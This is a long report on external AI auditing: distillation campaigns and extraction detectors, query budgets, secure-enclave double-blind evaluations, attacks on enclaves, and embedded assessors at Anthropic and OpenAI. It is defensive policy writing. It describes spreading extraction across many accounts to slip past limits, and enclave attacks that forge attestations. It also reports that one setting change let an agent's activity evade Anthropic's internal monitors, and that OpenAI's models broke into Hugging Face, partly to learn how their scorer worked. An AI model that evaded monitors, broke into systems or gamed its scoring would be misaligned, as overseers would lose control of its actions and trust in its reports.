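| Company that Anthropic held responsible | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
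|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 |

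The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. In a related complaint, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Limits on individual accounts do little to stop extraction because a campaign can spread its queries across many accounts. Accounts in the campaign from April to June averaged at most about 26 exchanges a day, and those in Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six. A daily limit low enough to affect these accounts would also stop many ordinary customers and almost any audit. At Alibaba's later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the average was as high as 850 per account, so a limit could have forced the company to use more accounts. But when Anthropic banned a group of nearly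 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, and it can require users to prove their identity. Uren doubts that identity checks will be enough, because a profitable grey market supplies false documents and recruits real people to complete the checks. Some AI companies also buy conversations that resellers have saved, and a limit on the buyer's own accounts cannot prevent this.

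Account limits still help against people without such resources. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to estimate how many answers to a prompt someone could generate before an unsafe one appears, and suggests using this estimate to set usage limits. Such a limit would hinder a user who repeats a request until the model gives an unsafe answer.

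### Watching traffic for extraction

A developer could also look for patterns across many requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) describes a method that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with earlier normal traffic:

difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

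If both batches contain the same mixture of topics, the difference between them is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the difference is larger than almost any found between two batches of normal traffic, so the developer can set it up without examples of attacks.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text from Wikipedia. The detector flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries, and 0.3% of normal batches. It flagged 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from an attack, but only 59% when a twentieth did.

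Much of the "normal" traffic came from standard datasets, such as film reviews and news articles, rather than real customers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested the same method on real chatbot conversations. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the method raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks. It detected 60% of simulated campaigns that used 50 accounts to collect maths answers.

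Khilar's own detector caught 93% of those campaigns with 0.7% false alarms. But the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts it monitored, a far larger share than a real campaign would probably have on a major service. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

One version of Khilar's detector raised no false alarms in 960 tests. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would put the false alarm rate below about 0.3%. But they covered only 24 separate weeks, and traffic within a week is related, so Khilar puts the upper limit at about 12%.

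An auditor's traffic could easily trigger such a detector. When harmless groups ran a public maths test from three or ten accounts, Khilar's detector flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. It detects a coordinated change of topic, and an audit often produces one.

Even a better detector cannot catch attacks that look identical to audits without also flagging some audits. Khilar proves that if a harmless group behaves exactly like an attack campaign in a fraction π of weeks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch no more than α/π of such campaigns. If auditors produced such traffic in 10% of weeks and the developer accepted 1% false alarms, the detector would miss at least 90% of these campaigns.

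Khilar's other paper uses the times at which requests start and finish instead of the content of the queries. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, this method could rank the rest with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of campaign software. But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys "looks exactly like a campaign", and an auditor who runs many tests at once might too.

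### Different limits for known auditors

Many of these problems arise because the developer doesn't know who is behind an account. An auditor under contract is a named organisation, so the developer can apply one budget to all its keys. The developer can tell its monitoring staff which keys belong to the audit, and have a person review any alarm before the system blocks a key. The contract can forbid training on the outputs and require the auditor to delete them afterwards. A dishonest auditor could still copy a narrow skill, but would find it harder to collect the tens of millions of exchanges seen in the largest campaigns.

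The developer and auditor can calculate the budget from the question the audit is meant to answer. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. They can multiply this by the number of requests in each trial and add an allowance to follow up unexpected results. If the developer sets a lower cap, the audit report should give the number of trials and the highest failure rate they can't rule out. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

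Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could bargain, for example by exchanging access to internals for more queries. Their results suggest that this could work for a fairness audit, but not for detecting falsified answers from predictions alone. In its September report, Anthropic supports "trusted access programs" for verified users of sensitive biology capabilities. This is a precedent for treating vetted users differently, although it concerns restricted content, not the number of queries.

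An exemption from query limits would need strict checks. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would probably attract the same people. An API key without a query limit is also worth more to a thief, so the developer should keep a spending cap on it and alert the auditor if the key is used in ways that weren't agreed.

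## Can auditors examine a model inside a secure enclave?

A query budget limits how much an auditor can collect, but it doesn't stop the developer from reading the auditor's questions. If the auditor runs a secret test through the developer's API, the developer could train on the test, deliberately or by accident. If the developer gives the auditor a copy of the weights instead, it has to trust the auditor not to lose them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

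A secure enclave could protect both the auditor and the developer. It is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which software it is running. The auditor sends in the questions, the developer sends in the model, and only the results that both have agreed to release come out. In 2026, Google let two outside evaluators test a small commercial model this way.

### How an enclave works

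Normally, whoever administers a server can read everything in its memory. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, using a key that exists only while the enclave is running. Even the server's operating system can't read the contents. The hardware also disables debugging features that someone could use to watch a program run, according to an Anthropic paper on confidential computing. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support enclaves, which made them practical for large language models.

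Outsiders need attestation as well as encryption to know what the enclave is doing with their data. Attestation is the enclave's signed proof of the software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. As each layer of software loads, from the operating system to the audit program, the enclave computes a hash of that layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip then signs the hashes.

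Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) why signed fingerprints are not enough. If nobody outside can rebuild the software, an auditor knows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the public source code and get the same fingerprint to confirm which program it is. That program must also be safe, so it has to leave out remote logins and restrict outgoing messages. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed it.

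### An audit step by step

Trask and colleagues call their procedure a double-blind evaluation, because the developer doesn't see the test and the auditor doesn't see the weights.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers the questions and the scoring code. Each can give the other a mock version with invented contents, so that both can write code that will work with the real thing.
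2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side requests an attestation and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. The request includes a number chosen by that side, so nobody can answer with an old report.
4. Both sides send their code and secrets to the enclave over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
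6. The enclave runs the test.
7. It sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and then shuts down.

Reviewing the code is difficult when the code is secret, because the program that runs a model reveals the architecture and the scoring code reveals what the auditor suspects. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions do things like adding two tables of numbers. None of them can send data out, so the other side knows the hidden code can't transmit anything, even though it doesn't know what the code calculates.

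### Whom each side must still trust

Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, whose lowest-level software is secret and whose certificates support every attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that the company hosting the server would need the chipmaker's help to break the enclave, so the two sides can rely on it if they think the host and the chipmaker are unlikely to collude. Both sides may also have to trust whoever checks the attestation, unless they check it themselves.

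The auditor has to trust the developer to supply the right model, because an enclave can prove that the weights didn't change during a test, but not that customers use the same weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, write that attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if something connects those weights to the public service. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting the enclave's signed results in a public registry, where users can look up the model they are talking to. For this to work, the public service also has to prove which model it is running.

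The developer has to trust its own reviewers to notice if the auditor's code releases more than it should. It also can't watch for misuse, because it can't see the prompts and answers. This hardly matters when a model with its safeguards on answers a fixed list of questions, but with a helpful-only model, a dishonest auditor could collect dangerous answers without the developer noticing. In hacking tests, secrecy could also interfere with the live monitoring that Anthropic began to require after the incidents of 2026. The developer could put a monitor inside the enclave, but the auditor would then have to approve the monitor's code and what it reports.

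### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software through which two organisations can submit and approve code for an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100.

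Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Writing, reviewing and approving the code took about 27 minutes of that. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says only that the run took under two hours.

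The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, but not whether the enclave could protect anything valuable. The external researcher could see the model's whole architecture, and according to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets.

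### The 2026 double-blind evaluation

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first evaluation with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare testing a model on leaked questions to giving a student an exam they have already seen. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study, which found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

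The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two organisations tested it separately. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute for AI auditing, used prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud server with Intel's TDX and a single H100. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

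The partners acknowledge several gaps in their technical report. Google's code for running Gemini includes proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the agreed list of safe functions did not cover all of it. Google told AVERI about these limits beforehand, and AVERI accepted them. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

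These gaps all weaken AVERI's protection. AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from Google, but Google owned the model, hosted the server and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the host, yet AVERI still depended on Google's honesty. The arrangement probably did make accidental leaks much less likely, because the prompts never passed through the systems where Google might have logged them. To guard against a dishonest developer, the auditor would want a different cloud company, an independent verifier and code that it could inspect or check against the agreed list.

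The evaluators also had only black-box access, so the trial did not test the enclave with deeper access. The enclave did protect their questions better than an API would. The trial used a small 2025 model that ran on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need many connected enclaves. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between graphics processors in such a cluster might reveal proprietary information about the model.

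Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a very capable model from tampering with its test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But they describe the enclave as taking fingerprints while software loads, so it would have to keep taking them during the test to catch later tampering.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers now agree secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible. It also describes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

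### Reading activations inside an enclave

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has designed an enclave for the kind of access that the Gemini evaluation left out. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, an auditor could copy activations, change them while the model runs and compute gradients with respect to the input. The auditor could also see which "experts" the model uses, which are parts of some large models that switch on only for certain tokens. The weights would stay in the enclave, and egress controls would restrict and record everything the auditor took out.

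Pour Demain tested part of this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. It copied the activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The test could show that the method works on a very large model, but it put no secrets at risk because GLM-5.1's weights are public. It also did not measure the resources needed to compute gradients.

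McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38% while the tool was running. They work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used, so these are a vendor's figures. Their detailed results give 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for a model that they don't name. The times below are for the unnamed model:

| How the model ran | Time without enclave protection | Time with it | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
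|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One instruction at a time, without the tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not reported |
| One instruction at a time, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the slowdown occurs because the tool makes the server's main processor send every instruction to the graphics processor separately. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But the tool copies activations by running a small piece of extra code after each layer, and a replayed recording would skip that code, so the tool has to turn the recording off.

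The enclave slows this down further because it encrypts the traffic between the two processors. The graphics processor still calculates at nearly full speed, but each message takes slightly longer, and each token now requires hundreds of messages instead of one. In the middle row, the model runs one instruction at a time without the tool, and the slowdown is already 33.1%. The tool's code adds only about five percentage points.

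Turning off the recording slows the model much more than the enclave does, making it about 3.6 times slower even without enclave protection. An auditor who reads activations in an enclave this way waits almost five times as long as someone who runs the model normally with no protection. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording for every layer except those the auditor wants to read, which could reduce both slowdowns. The present speed is probably acceptable for an audit of a few thousand transcripts.

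*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design with the same main parts: an enclave, a standard set of tools for reading the model's internals, and egress control. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production but says the tools still need to be built and tested. Pour Demain's test is a start on that work.

### What the results can still reveal

An enclave protects the weights while they are in use, but it doesn't limit what the results reveal about them. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layers of two OpenAI models using only API responses. An enclave would not have stopped them, because they never accessed the server's memory. An auditor who takes full logits or raw activations out of an enclave learns as much from them as from any other source, so protecting the weights also requires controls on what leaves the enclave.

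Limiting how much data may leave the enclave protects large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose an auditor may take out one megabyte a day. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1's weights would fill 744,000 megabytes, so copying them all would take about 2,000 years. But the model's hidden dimension fits in two bytes, and a prompt that defeats its safeguards might fit in a few hundred. To protect these small secrets, someone has to check what the results contain as well as their size.

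The same limit could also restrict which methods an auditor can use. Goyal and colleagues detected lies from summaries of 256 numbers per reply. At two bytes per number, summaries of 3,000 replies would take up about 1.5 megabytes, and the auditor could export them in two days. If each reply were 200 tokens long, the raw activations for the same 3,000 replies from one layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 would take up almost 10,000 megabytes. Exporting them would take 27 years, so the auditor would have to analyse them inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions.

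This works well when the auditor knows in advance what to calculate, as with a trained lie detector, but less well when the auditor finds something unexpected. In the sandbagging game, for example, probes that read activations reacted to a harmless habit of using double negatives. An auditor who received only one score per transcript would see that a probe had reacted but not which words had caused it. To find out, they would have to write new code and have both sides approve it. If each approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, approving 20 follow-up questions would take about nine hours, even with all the reviewers waiting on a call.

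An auditor who can't take raw activations out of the enclave can't reanalyse them later with a better method or give them to another researcher to check the findings. The developer may also learn from each new request what the auditor has started to suspect. Beers and Toner point out that model owners have so far been able to approve or refuse every question in OpenMined's system. They suggest that the law should require companies to allow important research even when they would rather refuse.

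A standard set of tools could remove much of the delay, because both sides would approve the tools once and the auditor could then use them in any order. The auditor would still need new approval for an analysis nobody had thought of when the tools were written. The developer could also let the auditor view raw activations on a screen inside the protected environment and check only what leaves it. That would help the auditor follow a lead but would not protect the small secrets. Embedded assessors, who work inside the developer, may be able to explore more freely.

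### Attacks on enclaves

Several recent attacks suggest that a host can break an enclave without the chipmaker's help. Some use an interposer, a small device that someone with physical access fits between a server's memory and its circuit board. In 2025, two such attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published that October, worked on newer DDR5 memory and therefore on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* reports that the device costs under $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the operating system.

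De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found in *DDRop* that Intel's and AMD's memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't check that the data are up to date. They used a device to make the processor accept old data as current, which let them forge attestations on Intel's TDX. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

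*Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* both describe how someone who already has high-level control of a server can attack its AMD enclaves with software alone.

| Attack | Published | Access needed | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves; false attestations, including for Nvidia graphics processors |
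| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical access and control of the server | Interference with Intel and AMD enclaves; forged attestations on Intel TDX |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the software that manages virtual machines | The ability to read and change an AMD enclave's memory; forged attestations |
| SKYFALL | 2026 | Privileged software on the server | Data from AMD enclaves |

The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's attestation is affected because it relies on an enclave in the main processor. Researchers have now broken the types of enclave used in Google's double-blind evaluation (Intel TDX) and the 2024 pilot (AMD SEV-SNP). An earlier attack, HyperTheft (2024), extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

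The chipmakers don't intend their enclaves to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that such attacks remain out of scope despite TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. AMD has given SKYFALL a vulnerability number.

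The danger from these attacks depends on who controls the server. If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights stay in its building, and a physical attack mainly threatens the auditor, because the developer could read the auditor's questions and forge the attestation. If the auditor hosts the enclave, the weights are at risk. Developers will therefore probably insist on hosting, which leaves the auditor with less protection than the term "double-blind" suggests. Having an outside cloud company host the enclave would reduce this conflict, but both sides would have to trust the company's staff and physical security.

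Attestation can also fail when the hardware works correctly. The security company Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to make the enclave run harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had commercial reasons to get this right, so a small evaluator building its first enclave should expect similar mistakes and pay for an outside review.

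An auditor could also verify a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send the questions to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from redirecting the connection. In the double-blind design, the enclave puts a fresh encryption key in its attestation to prevent this. Sardar's results are a reason to test that protection before relying on it.

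### Cryptographic proofs and encrypted computation

Cryptographers have developed other ways to compute on secret data that rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chipmaker. With homomorphic encryption, a developer could run its model on encrypted questions and return encrypted answers without being able to read either. In secure multi-party computation, two sides jointly calculate a result without showing each other their data. The classic example, from 1982, is two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing how much they own. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights while keeping the weights secret.

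Multi-party computation can in principle handle any calculation. The main obstacle is the extra computing and communication, which can be prohibitive, and someone also has to specify the whole calculation formally. Enclaves add far less overhead. Trask and colleagues cite less than 5% for the H100, and NVIDIA reports minimal overhead for a Qwen model on its newer Blackwell chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs could still be useful for spot checks. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and answer all the auditor's questions, after which the auditor would pick 30 answers at random and ask for a proof of each. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of the answers, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of catching it. The developer would have to generate only 30 proofs, however long the audit was. If the public service provided similar proofs, auditors could also check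 that customers were using the same model the auditors had tested, which an enclave in a separate test facility can't show.

In recomputation, a simpler kind of spot check, a trusted party with a copy of the weights repeats a sample of the work and checks whether the results match. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where researchers discussed recomputation alongside enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. Recomputation avoids the overhead of generating a proof, but someone outside the developer has to hold the weights unless the check runs in an enclave.

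## Is it safer to bring auditors inside the developer?

A developer can give a few vetted auditors a desk, a company laptop and an account on its internal systems, instead of having them send questions to a protected copy of the model in an enclave. These auditors are called embedded assessors, and they work without the model's weights leaving the developer's systems. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues define embedded assessors' access as comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work.

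### What working on site protects

Remote testing often sends passwords and API keys over the internet to an organisation whose security the developer doesn't control. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning that an attacker who took over this access might copy the weights, remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. When auditors work on its premises, the developer supplies the devices, decides what each account can open, logs what the auditors do and checks anything they want to take away.

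Working on site also makes it easier to investigate an unexpected finding. An auditor using an enclave may need both sides to approve new code for every follow-up question. An embedded assessor could look at raw activations on a company screen and ask the engineer who built the system to explain them.

An auditor inside the developer can also examine more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally. Those risks depend on the developer's monitors and procedures as well as on the model.

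METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting made an agent's activity look like a kind the monitors did not cover. Even full access to the model's activations would not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the software around the model.

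### What it exposes instead

Charnock and colleagues think that embedded assessments may put more intellectual property at risk than remote ones, even though they protect the weights better. Auditors who work in the developer's office can learn things that nobody meant to tell them. They may overhear a conversation about a coming product, or see a message about computing budgets in a channel that also discusses safety. Employees may also tell an auditor at lunch what they would not put in a document.

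Auditors also remember what they learn, and exit checks can't stop them from leaving with that knowledge. They can easily memorise a model's hidden dimension or a short prompt that defeats a filter. They can also remember that one developer's experiment failed, which could save a competitor months of work. METR worked inside two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2026 and plans to do more work at each.

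Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators under strict contracts could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. This argument is strong for know-how that many employees already have, but less convincing for an organisation that examines two rivals in the same year, which an employee would not normally do. Separate teams for each developer would help, but few people have the necessary skills.

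An embedded assessor's account is also worth attacking, because it may give access to internal tools and transcripts as well as a model. Evaluators are already targets; someone stole one of METR's API keys (METR, 2026). The developer's security staff can monitor an account on a company laptop, so the risk may be no greater than for an employee with the same permissions.

Several other industries have dealt with similar problems. The table combines safeguards and precedents that Charnock and colleagues describe with their likely cost to an audit:

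| Risk | Safeguard | Precedent | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files or notes leave the building | Company laptops; checks on anything the auditor takes out | In US patent cases, reviewers read source code on secured computers and cannot take copies | Other researchers cannot recheck the evidence, and the developer may see the auditor's notes |
| The auditor learns unrelated plans | A separate room; an escort | European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices | Fewer of the informal conversations that make working on site useful |
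| Someone steals or misuses an account | Permissions limited to the task; activity logs; quick cancellation | US federal security standards limit users to the access their tasks require | The auditor has to ask before following an unexpected lead |
| Know-how reaches a competitor | Vetting; non-disclosure agreements; a waiting period before certain jobs | Some senior US bank examiners cannot work for a bank they supervised for one year | Fewer qualified people may want the work |

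The banking rule is an imperfect precedent because it stops examiners from joining the bank they supervised, which mainly protects their independence. A developer worried about its secrets needs a rule that stops auditors from joining its competitors.

Auditors' reports can also become evidence in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an AI evaluator's findings too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts should require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to treat the findings as confidential.

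### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation. It covered seven questions the two sides agreed on beforehand. The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits, bringing the total to six. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

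The investigators, METR and Redwood, could not query the main model involved, which was OpenAI's. They could read what it had done, but could not rerun the episode with one detail changed to test an explanation. Anthropic ran such tests on Mythos 5 after its own incidents.

They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so they depended on OpenAI to select and supply the records. They had to ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts. Because three people could not read everything, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

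The investigation still produced the useful finding that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the program that scored them worked. But the terms were better suited to studying what the models had done than to studying whether they would do it again or whether OpenAI's security had been adequate.

### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

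Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

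OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

| Assessor and developer | Size or length | What it examines | What it may publish |
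|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management | Its own assessments, with redactions in categories set in advance; Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to escape human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
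| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A report with possible redactions, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | Independent reports, subject to OpenAI's general rules |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Length not announced | Models' internals during training | Lessons as the work proceeds; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

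Anthropic can require redactions in narrower categories than OpenAI can. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as the company's examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

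OpenAI's general rules allow it to redact confidential information and to ask for a delay before publication. A delay is clearly useful when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company repairs it. It is harder to defend when the finding would not help attackers, especially if the company is about to release the model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team after checking for security risks and conflicts of interest. This has a precedent in nuclear inspection, where states must consent to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request more access during the project and will report what OpenAI granted or refused.

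Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish anything about it. This is a serious restriction, because studying internal models is one of the main reasons for embedding assessors. The public will not see the full findings, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's managers.

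### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

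Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that even then, Apollo cannot publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

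Some of this is reasonable, because a remark in a corridor may be wrong and Slack mixes safety discussions with product plans and personal matters. But an employee who believes that managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it through a process those managers can see. Von Arx argues that informal conversations help auditors find what they have missed. A rule that let assessors talk to anyone, but required them to confirm facts before publishing, would protect OpenAI against false reports without identifying the employee.

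OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concerns that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

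Apollo did secure the right to explain such limits publicly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. When Apollo cannot reach a conclusion, it can at least say so in its report and explain why.

### What redaction removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a published report can leave out. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research, but with substantial uncertainty.

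METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot judge it. This matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

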